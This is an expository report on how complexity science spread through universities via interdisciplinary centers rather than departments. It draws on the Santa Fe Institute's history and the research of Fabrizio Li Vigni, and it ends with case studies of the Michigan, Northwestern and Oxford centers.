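# How complexity science spread through universities without departments of its own

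## What complexity science is, and what a department gives a field

Complexity science, or complex systems science, is the interdisciplinary study of systems with many interacting parts, such as ant colonies, cities, economies and the climate. Researchers mainly use mathematics and computer simulation. The field took its present name and shape in the mid-1980s around the Santa Fe Institute (SFI), a private research institute in New Mexico. A group of senior scientists, most of them physicists, founded SFI in 1984. Since then the field has entered universities mostly through research centers that draw their professors from older departments, and through short courses of study, summer schools, journals and a learned society. Very few universities have created a department for it.

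The Complex Systems Society defines complex systems as those whose parts together produce properties that are hard or impossible to infer from the parts alone. The usual word for this is emergence.

To study an epidemic, for example, researchers draw the population as a network, with a point for each person and a line for each regular contact, along which the infection can travel. Take two towns where people have four contacts each on average. In the first town everyone has exactly four. In the second, nine people in ten have two contacts and the tenth has 22. Suppose that chance alone decides who knows whom, and that the disease crosses any given line with probability 0.2. In the first town, a person who has just caught the disease has three contacts left to infect, since the fourth was the source, and so infects 0.6 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. In the second town, the well-connected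 tenth have 55 percent of all contacts (2.2 out of every 4), so the infection is more likely to reach them. A person reached along a line there has 13 contacts on average, 12 of them still to infect, and so infects 2.4 others, and the outbreak grows. The disease and the average number of contacts are the same in both towns. The outcomes differ because of how the contacts are distributed, which a doctor would not discover by examining the residents one at a time.

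Markets can behave in a similar way. Suppose some traders buy whenever a share looks cheap, while others follow the trend and sell after any fall. Bad news lowers the price by a dollar. If the trend-followers' selling makes each fall half as large as the one before, the price drops by a dollar, then 50 cents, then 25 cents, and so on, for a total of two dollars. If each fall is instead *a* times the last, a one-dollar shock lowers the price by 1/(1 − *a*) dollars, as long as *a* is below one. If there are so many trend-followers that *a* exceeds one, each fall is larger than the last, and the price keeps dropping until the bargain-hunters step in, even though no trader follows a rule for producing a crash.

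Both cases depend on whether a ratio (new infections per infection, new falls per fall) exceeds one. Such similarities are a large part of the field's appeal, because someone who has learned the mathematics in one subject can use it in another. How much they prove is disputed. The journalist John Horgan (1995), in *From Complexity to Perplexity*, an article for *Scientific American*, described the boldest case of the time. The physicist Per Bak had modelled a sandpile to which someone keeps adding sand. Its avalanches follow a power law, which means that avalanches of twice a given size are always rarer by the same factor. Bak saw the same pattern in earthquakes, stock prices and the extinction of species, and concluded that a common theory must explain it. Sidney Nagel and his co-workers at the University of Chicago then watched a real sandpile and found that it alternated between standing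 still and collapsing on a large scale. Bak replied that other experiments supported him. Horgan's own objection, which does not depend on who was right about sand, is that a bell curve fits both intelligence scores and the brightness of galaxies, yet hardly anyone thinks the two have a common cause.

SFI's founders nevertheless wanted a new discipline with a general theory. According to *Complexity sciences*, a study by the sociologist Fabrizio Li Vigni based on archives, laboratory visits and 198 interviews, they worked until the mid-1990s on a theory of "complex adaptive systems", meaning systems whose parts adjust as they go, such as economies and immune systems. Horgan's article did the project great damage. It quoted the biologist John Maynard Smith calling artificial life, the simulation of lifelike processes on computers and then an SFI specialty, "basically a fact-free science".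 Li Vigni writes that SFI's trustees and scientific advisers responded by removing some people and officially dropping the search for a general theory, and that the institute's members then turned to narrower theories of subjects such as contagion, aging and the growth of cities. The article was probably not the whole cause, since several of Horgan's doubters belonged to SFI. One of its researchers, Melanie Mitchell, told him that she did not even know what a unified theory would mean.

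### What a department controls

A subject can keep its place in universities without a general theory. Björn Hammarfelt, in an encyclopedia entry on academic disciplines, points out that many of them, especially in the humanities and social sciences, contain several competing ways of doing research. He uses psychology as an example, following the historian Kurt Danziger. Psychologists took over the study of personality and motivation, among other areas, far more easily than they could integrate them intellectually, and psychology became fragmented but remained a single discipline. Such a subject survives from one generation to the next largely because it has departments, university units that can hire and tenure professors, admit doctoral students and grant degrees in their own subject.

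When a department hires, its members write the advertisement and so decide which kind of expert the university will look for. When an assistant professor comes up for tenure (a post that is permanent except in unusual circumstances), the senior members judge the candidate's work by the standards of their own subject before the case goes to the university's administration. The department's members also choose its doctoral students and set their required courses, and so decide what every later member of the profession will learn. Those courses need teachers every year, which is the department's best argument for its budget. The money for salaries recurs without a new grant proposal, and when a professor retires, the department can usually make a case for hiring another of the same kind.

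A center, which some universities call an institute, has much less. It organizes research across departments. The University of California calls a center an "organized research unit", which UC Regents' *Regents Policy 2307* (1993) defines as primarily an interdepartmental group of faculty members and students engaged in research. The campuses add their own rules, such as UC Irvine's *Organized Research Unit Guidelines* and UC Santa Cruz's *Organized Research Unit (ORU) Review Process*.

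| Power | Department | Center at the University of California |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Chooses professors for posts in its own budget | UC Regents allow it no budgeted faculty posts |
| Tenure | Senior members judge the case first | Confers no professorial titles; its professors hold theirs through departments |
| Doctoral admissions | Selects students for a degree in its own subject | Works with students whom departments have admitted |
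| Required courses | Sets them for its own students | UC Irvine gives it no jurisdiction over courses or curricula |
| Budget | Salaries recur from year to year | Relies on outside grants with some core support; UC Santa Cruz reviews it at least every five years |

The last row matters more than it may seem. Outside money is central to the design of these units. UC Santa Cruz's *Organized Research Units (ORUs)*, for example, lists drawing on government, foundation and industry funds among their tasks. After 15 years, and at every later review, a center at Santa Cruz must also justify its continued existence on scholarly grounds and on the campus's priorities. Universities review departments too, but they seldom ask a department such as physics to justify its existence.

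These rules vary by university. UC Santa Barbara's *GENERAL ORU INFORMATION* bars centers from teaching courses for credit but allows specific exceptions. The University of Hawaii goes much further. State funding lets its research units have permanent faculty positions, and a professor can hold tenure in one. These are the two powers that California withholds most firmly, and a center that has them differs from a small department mainly in regard to students and degrees. So a center *usually* cannot tenure professors by itself, but the strength of a particular center depends on what its own university allows.

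An ordinary center can still run seminars and conferences, apply for grants that no single department would seek, train students and give them access to equipment, and bring together people who would otherwise not have met.

### A physicist joins a center

Imagine a physicist who studies epidemics on networks and has just become an assistant professor of physics. She accepts an invitation to join the complex systems center on her campus as an affiliate, meaning a professor who is employed by a department and takes part in a center without getting pay or tenure from it. The center offers her a seminar, perhaps a desk and a little seed money, and the company of an ecologist and an economist who use much the same equations. When she comes up for tenure some years later, the physicists vote on her case and the center has no vote. Even if her best paper is one she wrote with the economist, the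 physicists decide how much it counts.

She might instead have negotiated a joint appointment, a post shared by two or more units, each with a say in hiring and promotion. Under the California rules, the center could not provide half of the post because it has no posts to give. That half would have to come from a second department, such as public health, and she would have two sets of senior colleagues to satisfy. Some joint appointments cross institutions. Horgan described the computer scientist John Holland, one of the best-known theorists of complex adaptive systems, as having joint appointments at the University of Michigan and SFI.

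Our physicist also has a doctoral student, who applied to the physics department, took its examinations and will leave with a doctorate in physics. He takes a few courses in networks and simulation to earn a graduate certificate, a short set of courses added to a master's or doctorate in another subject. Employers can see from the certificate that he has extra training. It does not qualify him for a job as a professor of complexity science, because there are hardly any such jobs, and the advertisements he reads are for physicists.

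### Whether a field can train and employ its successors

Sociologists who ask whether a field is a discipline are asking more or less about the student's position. Martin Guntau and Hubert Laitko, whom Li Vigni quotes, held that the main purpose of giving a discipline its institutions is to keep its activity going "through reproduction of its potential", meaning that a discipline produces the people who will carry it on. Hammarfelt reproduces a definition by the sociologist Stephen Turner, in which people earn a degree with a particular name and some of them take posts in units that grant the same degree, so that students trained at one university can become professors at another. Richard Whitley, also in Hammarfelt's survey, calls disciplines units of labor-market control. Kreutzer (2025), in *Scientific Disciplines*, likewise includes educating trainees and creating employment markets among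 the things that disciplines do.

Yves Gingras (1991), in *L’institutionnalisation de la recherche en milieu universitaire et ses effets*, modelled how disciplines form inside universities and argued that the university changed at every stage. In his history of Canadian physics, physicists first obtained a place in the university that suited their research and let the group renew itself over the long run. Only then did they begin to build a social identity. Complexity science developed in nearly the reverse order. It had a name, famous backers and several popular books within its first decade, but few university posts followed.

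SFI's founders originally planned an institute that would grant doctorates and have no departments, according to John German's *Conception to birth*, the institute's own account of its early years. That would have given complexity science most of what a department gives a field without requiring a university's consent. A 1984 vision statement put the required endowment at about $250 million; the physicist Murray Gell-Mann wanted $300 million. At a payout of four percent a year, $250 million would have yielded $10 million annually, while SFI's entire budget in 1985 was $83,000. David Pines, one of the founders, recalled that they did not formally give up the plan until after 1991, when it was clear that they had no hope of achieving it. So SFI lost its chance to train its own successors because it lacked money, some years before it gave up its general theory under criticism. By 1995, Horgan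 reported, it supported six full-time researchers in Santa Fe, while 50 "external faculty" worked elsewhere.

Li Vigni concludes, plausibly, that complexity science fails the test. He found few doctorates or other degrees under its name, and researchers still identified academically with their home subjects. Of the 115 complexity scientists he interviewed, only six still believed in making it a discipline, and five of those were people whose main work was founding institutes and raising money for them. His interviews centered on SFI and its counterpart in Paris, so the figure isn't a survey of the whole field, though one would expect to find supporters of a discipline in those places.

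The sociologist Jerry Jacobs's version of the test requires a discipline to have degree-granting departments in a large number of colleges and universities. Jacobs himself thought that astronomy might not qualify, although no one considers it a passing fashion. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin suggested that when a discipline's institutions come under threat, its ideas may survive in a new organizational setting. If so, the survival of a field's ideas need not depend on the survival of its posts. Complexity science is a fairly clear test case because it cannot employ most of the people it trains, yet some forty years after its founding it still has dozens of centers, an annual international conference and a body of researchers who use its name at least some of the time. Li Vigni calls this sort of loose alliance a "scientific platform". Can a field that fails the test of a discipline still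 last, and can it matter to the disciplines that continue to employ its members?

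## How many centers were founded, of what kinds, and who paid

The number of complexity institutes worldwide grew from a couple in 1980 to about sixty by 2010. Li Vigni gives the years in which the total passed ten, twenty and forty, which is enough to estimate the growth rate.

| Period | Number of institutes | New institutes per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1994 | 2 to 10 | 0.6 | 6 years |
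| 1994–2001 | 10 to 20 | 1.4 | 7 years |
| 2001–2005 | 20 to 40 | 5 | 4 years |
| 2005–2010 | 40 to 60 | 4 | 8.5 years |

For two decades the number of centers doubled every six or seven years, and then in four. The doubling time lengthened again after 2005, but new centers kept opening at nearly the same rate, so two thirds of the sixty date from 2001 or later. They were on every continent except Africa, with concentrations in the United States, Britain and France. The total leveled off after 2010, and by 2021 Li Vigni thought it was probably falling, since some centers had closed.

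The count comes from an informal list. In *It's Been 10 Years*, the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram (2012) plotted the founding dates of all the "complexity institutes" that he and his colleagues could find. He warned that the list doubtless omitted some excellent institutes, and that those already running before 1986 had originally done something rather different. Wolfram had started a Center for Complex Systems Research at the University of Illinois in the 1980s, which he calls the first in the field, but he found progress too slow and turned to making software in 1986.

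Half of the institutes he identified gave him no founding date. These can't be plotted on a curve by founding date, so if the curve reached sixty, the full list should have had about 120 names, unless he guessed the missing dates. Institutes that had closed before 2012 or had only just opened were also less likely to get onto the list. Missing the new ones would make growth after 2005 look slower than it was. For later years, Li Vigni had his own laboratory visits and "a quick Internet tour". It seems safe to say that several dozen centers existed by 2010 and that most of those with known dates were less than ten years old, but the doubling times are rough estimates.

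### Six kinds of center

The sixty or so institutes were less alike than their names suggest. After visiting about a dozen, Li Vigni distinguished at least six kinds, mainly by their relation to the Santa Fe Institute.

Some centers are older than the Santa Fe Institute (SFI) and later adopted parts of its program. One was the Centre de Recherche en Épistémologie Appliquée (CREA), which the philosophers Jean-Pierre Dupuy and Jean-Marie Domenach founded at the École Polytechnique in France in 1982. Li Vigni also includes the Brussels center that Grégoire Nicolis built around the Nobel laureate Ilya Prigogine. That center opened in 1991, so it belongs in this group only if one counts Prigogine's earlier work.

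Other centers copy SFI closely in what they study and in their appeal to private donors. The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam founded one, the New England Complex Systems Institute, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1996. The complex systems institutes in Paris and Lyon, which opened around 2005, also took SFI as their model, but they rely mainly on public money and have dropped some of its methods and added others.

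Ali Cinar and Fouad Teymour, two chemical engineers who had read SFI's publications, founded a center at the Illinois Institute of Technology in Chicago in 2003. Its modelers work with experimentalists, whereas SFI houses only theorists. Elsewhere, the label "complexity" is mostly a convenient, respectable name for a group of researchers from several disciplines who need one. Li Vigni's examples include the Namur Institute for Complex Systems in Belgium.

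The Max Planck Institute for the Physics of Complex Systems in Dresden has no such connection. Its physicists use "complex" in a sense current in the physics of matter since the 1970s. Li Vigni found that researchers at institutes like this often knew nothing of SFI, and that some despised it.

The boundaries between these groups are blurred. Timoteo Carletti, who founded the Namur institute and directed it from 2010 to 2014, had earlier worked with former SFI members on a European project in Venice, so even there the label came with some personal connection to SFI. Li Vigni does not say how many institutes belong to each kind, so the total is a poor measure of SFI's influence. SFI still took credit for the new centers, writing in its annual report for 2007 that "imitation is the sincerest form of flattery".

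### Few residents and many visitors

Most of these institutes, whatever their origin, follow the pattern SFI set, with a small permanent staff and many other people who come and go. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *SFI welcomes 11 new external researchers*, its founders wanted renowned scholars as its faculty. Most of those scholars have never moved to New Mexico. They are "external faculty" who hold posts at universities and other institutions elsewhere and spend a few weeks a year in Santa Fe. The institute appoints more of them each year, and appointed ten in 2025. They connect it to more than 70 institutions, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *SFI welcomes new 2025 external professors* (2025).

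The Santa Fe Institute says in a job advertisement that it has, on average, 12 resident faculty, 17 postdoctoral fellows who stay for up to three years, more than 100 external faculty and 1,000 visitors a year. Horgan's figures for 1995 were six full-time researchers and 50 external ones. Both groups have roughly doubled since then, so there are still about eight external members for each resident.

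The arrangement is a bargain for the institute because the external professors' universities employ them, even during their visits. If 100 external professors each came for three weeks a year, they would contribute 300 weeks of work, about as much as six full-time residents. The institute's website would also list their names all year.

In *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent*, Li Vigni (2025) argues that this "lean" model is a large part of why SFI found so many imitators. A founder needs some offices, a few permanent staff and computers, which even a university cutting its budget can usually provide. The computers cost little. SFI replaced its whole computing cluster in 2013 for $50,000, and in 2019 and 2020 it spent about two percent of a $12 million budget on technology.

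A university that already employs the professors, as Michigan, Northwestern and Oxford did, can start a center with even less. *Simply Complex* describes CoCo, a center at Binghamton University in New York State, which began in 2007 as a group with a seminar series. It had no business plan, mission statement or money for coffee. Ten years later it was still running and had started an annual conference, and some of its members had won a grant from the Army Research Office to study collective leadership.

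External members also took SFI's model home. The biomathematician Ricard Solé became an external professor at SFI in 1997 and founded the Complex Systems Lab in Barcelona the next year. Michel Morvan, who directed the Lyon institute, was an external professor from 2004 to 2013. Others learned the model from SFI's publications or, in several countries, from its summer schools.

Such a center is cheap to start and, for the same reasons, easy to close. A university that closes a chemistry department has to deal with tenured professors, students halfway through their degrees and a building full of equipment. When a visiting institute closes, the visitors stop coming, the affiliates stay in their own departments, and another group takes over the offices. Few people lose a permanent job, so few have a strong reason to fight the decision.

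### Why they own computers and hardly any laboratories

Complexity scientists study cells, brains and cities, yet almost none of the institutes modelled on SFI has a microscope, a centrifuge or a brain scanner. Many scientists in the field attribute this to the subject itself. When the parts of a system affect one another, the system's equations are usually ones nobody can solve by hand, so researchers have to work through them step by step on a computer.

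Li Vigni accepts that simulation needs computers but denies that this explains the lack of laboratories. Other scientists study the same cells in laboratory experiments, and the same cities through surveys and interviews. Researchers can also combine simulation with laboratory work, as they do at BioEmergences, a laboratory outside Paris, where they film developing organisms through advanced microscopes and build computer models of how the cells behave.

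SFI's founders had wanted laboratories. The articles of incorporation they signed in 1984 list running laboratories among the institute's purposes, and Murray Gell-Mann told his colleagues that there would be experimental as well as theoretical work. According to the journalist Mitchell Waldrop, the founders at first hoped to raise up to $100 million, but one document from 1984 sets a target of $230 million, including $80 million for forty professorial chairs, $60 million for hiring a hundred scientists, and $20 million for laboratories, offices and seminar rooms. SFI's budget passed $1 million by 1988 and settled at around $12 million in the early 2000s. Daniel Stein, a physicist who was at SFI in its first years, told Li Vigni that an experimental program would have cost far more than the founders could raise.

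In 1993 SFI tried to buy a house in a prosperous residential district in the hills of Santa Fe. Some residents wrote to the newspapers to complain about the extra traffic, the loss of green space and the possibility that SFI would go bankrupt and sell to someone worse. A few suspected SFI of being a government think tank. The city's Board of Adjustment, which settles zoning disputes, allowed the purchase, but SFI had to do without student dormitories and promise that nobody would work there with hazardous chemicals, biological facilities or radioactive material. SFI's vice president, Bruce Abell, assured the board that "the only experiments are conducted on whiteboards and computers".

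Li Vigni adds a third cause, which is that physicists like to look for simple mathematical order in messy phenomena. Of 26 SFI students and researchers whose backgrounds he lists for 2001, 19 came from physics, computer science or mathematics and only four from the life sciences. After one workshop, the archaeologist George Gumerman complained to Gell-Mann about the assumption that archaeologists could learn about complexity only from SFI's experts.

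Of the three causes, the zoning dispute probably mattered least. SFI had already gone nine years without laboratories when it made its promise, and Abell told the board that it was not contemplating any. A rule in one American town also does little to explain why institutes in other countries have so few. Lack of money and the dominance of physicists are more general causes, and they reinforce each other, since theorists are the cheapest scientists to house. After Horgan's article, SFI tried to get closer to experiment. Its 1996 call for postdoctoral fellows favored applicants who planned to go elsewhere to do experiments or collect data.

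### What set off the boom, and who paid for it

Founding an institute of this kind cost about as little in 1992 as in 2002, so low cost alone cannot explain why the number doubled between 2001 and 2005. The engineer Paul Bourgine tried to set up a French equivalent of SFI in the 1990s and failed. Conditions had changed by the following decade, when he tried again and succeeded with the Paris institute.

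Li Vigni thinks it was very likely the success of network theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. The two towns of the earlier epidemic example show what was new in it. When chance alone decides who knows whom, the number of people that each new case infects is

*R* = *T* × (⟨*k*²⟩ − ⟨*k*⟩) / ⟨*k*⟩,

where *T* is the probability that the disease crosses a given line, ⟨*k*⟩ is the average number of contacts, and ⟨*k*²⟩ is the average of the squared number of contacts. Squaring gives the best-connected people a great deal of weight. Both towns have an average of four contacts, but ⟨*k*²⟩ is 16 in the first and 52 in the second. The fraction is therefore 3 in one and 12 in the other, which gives the earlier results of 0.6 and 2.4 new infections per case.

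Li Vigni cites a 2001 paper in which the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani considered networks where the number of contacts follows a power law. In many such networks the average squared number of contacts, ⟨*k*²⟩, keeps growing as the network gets larger, so even a barely infectious virus can spread in a large enough one. This was a surprising result about a practical problem, and it needed no laboratory. Researchers could apply the same methods to proteins, airports or friendships if they had a list of the connections.

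Guillaume Beslon, a former director of the Lyon institute, instead told Li Vigni that the ideas were old and that computing power had finally become cheap enough to use them by the early 2000s. That may be part of it, but the philosopher Franck Varenne uses the spread of personal computers to explain why the field won recognition in the 1980s. The same cause doesn't easily explain why few institutes were founded then and many twenty years later. The case for network theory is stronger, though it rests mostly on the coincidence of dates.

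European Commission money arrived a little after the boom had begun. Between 2004 and 2015 the Commission spent more than 100 million euros on projects labeled "complex systems". This figure is best treated as an informed estimate, because Li Vigni got it by e-mail from a British mathematician who had evaluated such projects. Over eleven years it averages at least nine million euros a year for all of Europe, roughly what SFI alone was spending.

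The timing suggests that the Commission prolonged the boom more than it caused it. The number of institutes had been climbing fast since 2001 and stopped climbing around 2010, five years before the funding ended. Most of the grants were for research projects, which could pay for postdocs and meetings for a few years but did not endow anything. Some of the money probably went to other subjects. A Commission official told Li Vigni that the field had looked "sexy" enough to attract applicants who falsely claimed to have ideas from complex systems science.

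SFI had raised its money differently. Its founders gave some of their own, including George Cowan, who donated money for the house in the hills. They raised the rest through their connections; they "knew everybody", as the institute's bulletin later put it. The first public contribution came from the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic research. Early private money came from the MacArthur Foundation and the bank Citicorp, which hoped for an alternative to mainstream economics' approach to financial markets. Li Vigni, in *Hayek at the Santa Fe Institute*, describes the result as an "agile organization" in a competitive environment, but objects that its fundraising tends to turn science into a commodity.

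Private money has a practical advantage for an institute without professorships of its own. Donors can lose interest too, but they need not all do so in the same year, whereas a change in EU funding priorities affects every institute that depends on the same program.

### Closures

The Santa Fe Institute (SFI) has outlasted the boom. Its *Complexity Postdoctoral Fellowship* (2026) invited applications until September 30, 2026, for fellowships starting in 2027. CREA, which was two years older, no longer exists. Li Vigni also names three centers that seemed inactive by 2021, at National Central University in Taiwan, the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing and the University of Queensland in Australia. He judged them by their websites, which is weak evidence, but outsiders often have little else to go on because a center whose members all have jobs elsewhere can stop meeting without anybody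 announcing that it has closed.

Universities kept opening centers after the boom. The mathematician Erik Bollt founded the Clarkson Center for Complex Systems Science at Clarkson University, in northern New York State, in 2017. Bollt, di Bernardo and colleagues recall in *Memorial for Dr. Erik Bollt* (2026) that the center hosted many international visitors, sponsored local workshops and helped develop interdisciplinary research across the campus. Erik Bollt, its first director, died suddenly in December 2025. His chair was in mathematics, so under the usual rules the mathematicians will decide whether their next professor works on complex systems.

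## How the Michigan, Northwestern and Oxford centers work

The University of Michigan opened a complexity center in 1999, Oxford in 2003 and Northwestern in 2004. All three are old enough to have lost founders, run out of grants and changed hosts, while Clarkson University is only now finding out whether its center can outlast its founder. The three centers began in much the same way, with a few interested professors and a little money from outside the departments. Michigan then gave its center a share in professors' posts, and Northwestern had two of its schools run its center jointly. Oxford's center relied on one grant after another, and it is the only one of the three that seems to have stopped meeting.

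### Michigan

In the 1980s Arthur Burks, Robert Axelrod, Michael Cohen and John Holland began meeting at Michigan to talk about complex adaptive systems. Their group, BACH, took its name from their initials. According to the *History* of Michigan's Center for the Study of Complex Systems, the biologist William Hamilton, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the microbiologist Michael Savageau joined later. Melanie Mitchell, one of Horgan's doubters at SFI, was also a member.

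In 1999 the office of Michigan's vice president for research set up the Center for the Study of Complex Systems as a formal organization for complexity science, with the mathematician Carl Simon as its first director. In July 2005 the center moved into the College of Literature, Science, and the Arts, which also contains the departments of physics, mathematics, sociology and political science.

The center's move to a college probably mattered more than its founding. A vice president for research can pay to start a project, but the office normally has no professors or students of its own. A college has both, and its salary budget recurs every year. The University of Michigan's job advertisement *Assistant Professor* (2024) was for a tenure-track professor of complex systems science at the center. The post could be entirely in the center or shared with a department, and the center asked applicants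 who preferred a shared post to suggest a department.

In autumn 2025, the University of Michigan Center for the Study of Complex Systems advertised for someone to run its office. The advertisement, *Center Coordinator*, listed duties that included handling professors' recruitment, annual and promotion reviews, leaves and sabbaticals. Centers at the University of California have hardly any such work because they have no faculty posts. Michigan's center is closer to the research units in Hawaii, or to a small department without a doctoral program. It offers students a minor and a graduate certificate.

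### Core faculty and affiliates

The core faculty are the professors with the closest ties to Michigan's center. Around 2018 there were eight, plus one who had retired. They came from physics, mathematics, sociology, political science, ecology, public policy and the School of Information, and several belonged to two of these. Most or all seem to have held joint appointments, which the 2024 advertisement calls a tradition at the center. Their titles often reflect these appointments. Kalamazoo College's *Board Members*, which lists advisers to the college's own complexity center, gives Scott Page's title as "Professor of Political Science, Complex Systems, and Economics". The *complex systems* page of The University Record, the University of Michigan's newspaper, describes Mark Newman as a professor of physics and complex systems.

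Suppose that Michigan gives the physicist from the earlier example, who studies epidemics on networks, a joint appointment, half in physics and half in complex systems. Normally each unit pays half of her salary and gets half of her teaching, so the physicists cannot choose her by their own criteria alone. If she leaves for another university, the center still has its half of the post and can offer to share the next appointment with physics or another department.

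Now suppose she is an affiliate. She can join the center's research groups and grant proposals, or help to run it, and she can stop whenever she likes. If she leaves, the physics department keeps the whole post and may replace her with someone who works on lasers, because the center has nothing to bargain with.

Half-posts also let a center take part in more appointments on the same budget. If all eight core professors had divided their posts evenly, the center would have had a say in eight appointments for the price of four, but it would have needed a willing department for each one.

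Michigan has published two different figures for the size of the center. The center's history page lists 40 professors, eight core and 32 affiliated, of whom more than half took an active part. The page is undated, but the eight core professors match the people in a group photograph there from about 2018. The advertisement for the coordinator, from autumn 2025, gives more than 50 participating professors.

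The center may have gained ten or more members in about seven years. It may also have changed whom it counts, because "participating" is looser than "affiliated" and could include anyone who has worked on one of its projects. The number of core professors is a better measure of the center's strength than either total, because the center shares their posts.

The center has looked for outside funding for new posts. In *Assistant Professor* (2024), a separate advertisement from the same summer, the University of Michigan Center for the Study of Complex Systems sought candidates to nominate for a university-wide hiring program. Michigan and the National Institutes of Health, the US government's main funder of medical research, planned to spend $79 million on recruiting and supporting 30 new professors. That is about $2.6 million each, far more than a center's seed fund could cover.

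The center can nominate candidates for the program, but so can other units. The candidates' research must suit the National Institutes of Health, so a specialist in epidemics or aging has a much better chance than one in traffic jams. The University of Michigan was recruiting for the center through the same program in autumn 2026, with a deadline of October 12 and a start in August 2027.

Doctoral students at the University of Michigan Center for the Study of Complex Systems lead the Complex Systems Advanced Academic Workshop, where they host speakers and hold informal sessions. According to IGERT's *Complex Systems Advanced Academic Workshop*, a progress note from a federal traineeship program, Michigan's graduate school had paid for the workshop for six years, and two of the program's trainees were then running it. In April 2026 the center's website still listed the workshop, along with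 recordings of the center's seminars and an undergraduate society that met on Thursday evenings.

The center also advertised for a lecturer of its own for the 2026–27 academic year in *LEO Lecturer I*, a notice on the National Council for the Social Studies' job board. The contract runs for one year and may be extended. A full-time lecturer at the center usually teaches three courses a semester. Having its own lecturer lets the center staff courses without waiting for a department to lend it someone.

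### Northwestern

Julio Ottino, the dean of Northwestern's McCormick School of Engineering, and Daniel Diermeier, a professor at its Kellogg School of Management, started the Northwestern Institute on Complex Systems (NICO) in 2004. They thought that the same theories of complex systems could serve many disciplines. As at Michigan, the vice president for research was in charge of the institute at first.

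About six years later the university transferred NICO to the engineering and business schools, which have run it jointly ever since. *NICO Announces New Co-Director; New Administrative Home*, from Northwestern's McCormick School of Engineering, reported nearly three dozen participating professors. Michigan's center had also spent six years under a vice president before it moved into a college. Six years is about long enough for a university to see whether people keep participating, though two cases don't establish a pattern.

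NICO has two directors. Since at least 2010, one has been Brian Uzzi, a sociologist at Kellogg, and the other has come from engineering. The roboticist Kevin Lynch succeeded William Kath in the engineering post. Luís Amaral held it from 2013 until February 2023, when the applied mathematician Daniel Abrams took over.

"Core" has a different meaning at Northwestern than at Michigan. In August 2026 the Northwestern Institute on Complex Systems (NICO) listed 36 core faculty, all of whom held posts in a school or department, so this report classes them as affiliates. Thirteen worked in the engineering school and five at Kellogg, while the computer scientist Uri Wilensky divided his time between engineering and education. The other 17 came from outside engineering and Kellogg, the two schools that run NICO, and included a seismologist, an anthropologist who studies gut microbes, and a sociologist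 who studies gun violence.

Many of the 36 have extra titles "by courtesy". Abrams, for example, is a professor of engineering sciences and applied mathematics, and by courtesy a professor of physics and astronomy. A courtesy title normally brings no salary and no vote. Students can see from his that he is willing to supervise them, and the physicists pay nothing for it. This is why universities give such titles far more readily than they divide a salary.

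NICO has hardly grown, from nearly three dozen members around 2010 to 36 in 2026, but its membership has changed. Six of the 36 were assistant professors, and since most universities decide on tenure within about seven years, these six must have come long after 2010. Another member, Ágnes Horvát, was a postdoc at NICO from 2013 to 2015, working among people from many departments. NICO could not give her a professorship, but one of those departments eventually hired her, and she is now an associate professor of communication studies.

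The Northwestern Institute on Complex Systems (NICO) keeps its members together mainly through a weekly seminar, held on Wednesdays at noon in Chambers Hall and on Zoom. According to the institute's *Wednesdays@NICO*, the audience ranges from graduate students to senior professors and comes from every school of the university. The institute's *Wednesdays@NICO Seminar* lists the same hour and building in November 2015, and the institute had speakers booked for November 4 and 11, 2026.

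A regular hour helps because affiliates have no obligation to the center and will come only if it is easy. A reading group also meets over lunch, and since 2017 NICO has held networking lunches where professors discuss research they might do together. Abrams and Uzzi now study such conversations. With a two-year award from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, they and a colleague are recording scientific brainstorms to follow ideas from when someone first voices them to the collaborations that result.

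The purpose of the Northwestern Institute on Complex Systems (NICO) has shifted in a way that recalls SFI. *About NICO* gives the institute's original goal as finding fundamental principles that govern complex systems. Its present mission is to "incubate innovative collaborations" on society's problems using complexity, networks and artificial intelligence. Researchers in fields as different as seismology and sociology can pursue this mission without agreeing on any principles.

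### A gift of $25 million

Northwestern's second complexity institute, the Ryan Institute on Complexity, was announced on September 6, 2023 (Bleizeffer, 2023, *$25 Million Gift Funds Kellogg’s First-Of-Its-Kind Research Institute For Complex Problems*). The Ryan Family Foundation funded it with a $25 million gift. The family had already given the university $480 million in 2021 for research and a new football field (Fore and Suarez, 2023, *Northwestern’s Kellogg school is establishing a new $25 million institute*, in *Fortune*).

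The new institute belongs to Kellogg alone. Its directors are Uzzi, the physicist Dashun Wang and the economist Benjamin Jones, all Kellogg professors who are also on NICO's list. In *Great Minds*, an interview with the three in Kellogg magazine, Wang says the moment was right because the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics had gone to work on complex systems. The gift is to pay for new courses at Kellogg, an annual conference, and what Jones calls a "dry lab", a research group with a permanent team and shared tools, like a laboratory, that works on large data sets. Wang's group has people with doctorates in political science, sociology, economics, computer science and applied mathematics.

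Kellogg could invest the gift and spend four percent of it, or $1 million, each year indefinitely, or it could spend the gift over ten years at $2.5 million a year. Either sum would support many postdocs. The whole gift is a tenth of what SFI's founders thought in 1984 that they needed for an institute that could grant its own doctorates.

It's hard to tell whether the gift helps or weakens NICO. Kellogg now has more reason to employ people who work on complexity, and some of them will presumably join NICO. But an engineer or a biologist at NICO has no direct claim on the money, and Uzzi now has two institutes to direct. The events the Ryan Institute on Complexity scheduled for October and November 2026 were three talks on artificial intelligence and economics, organized with Northwestern's economists. One was canceled. This is a small sample, but the talks are what one would expect from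 a business school.

The Ryan Institute on Complexity describes itself as the only complexity institute housed entirely in a business school. The qualifier "entirely" matters because the directors of Oxford's complexity center had their offices in the Saïd Business School for years. Uzzi sat on the center's international advisory board.

### Oxford

Oxford's center was the CABDyN (Complex Agent-Based Dynamic Networks) Complexity Centre. An agent-based model is a simulation in which each person, animal or firm follows its own rules, and the researcher watches what they do together. The center began in July 2003 with six months of seed money from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British government funder.

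A series of grants followed, most of them for two or three years. The main ones are listed below, with dates from the CABDyN Complexity Centre's *Current Grants*.

| Dates | Who paid | What for |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2003 | EPSRC | Starting a research cluster |
| February–July 2004 | Oxford's Research Development Fund | Keeping the cluster going |
| January 2005–December 2006 | The same fund, with help from the Saïd Business School | Developing the cluster |
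| February 2005–May 2008 | European Commission | Measuring and modeling networks, with five European partners |
| April 2008–March 2011 | EPSRC | How social, economic and communication networks change over time |
| August 2008–July 2011 | Oxford's Institute for Science, Innovation and Society | The seminar series |
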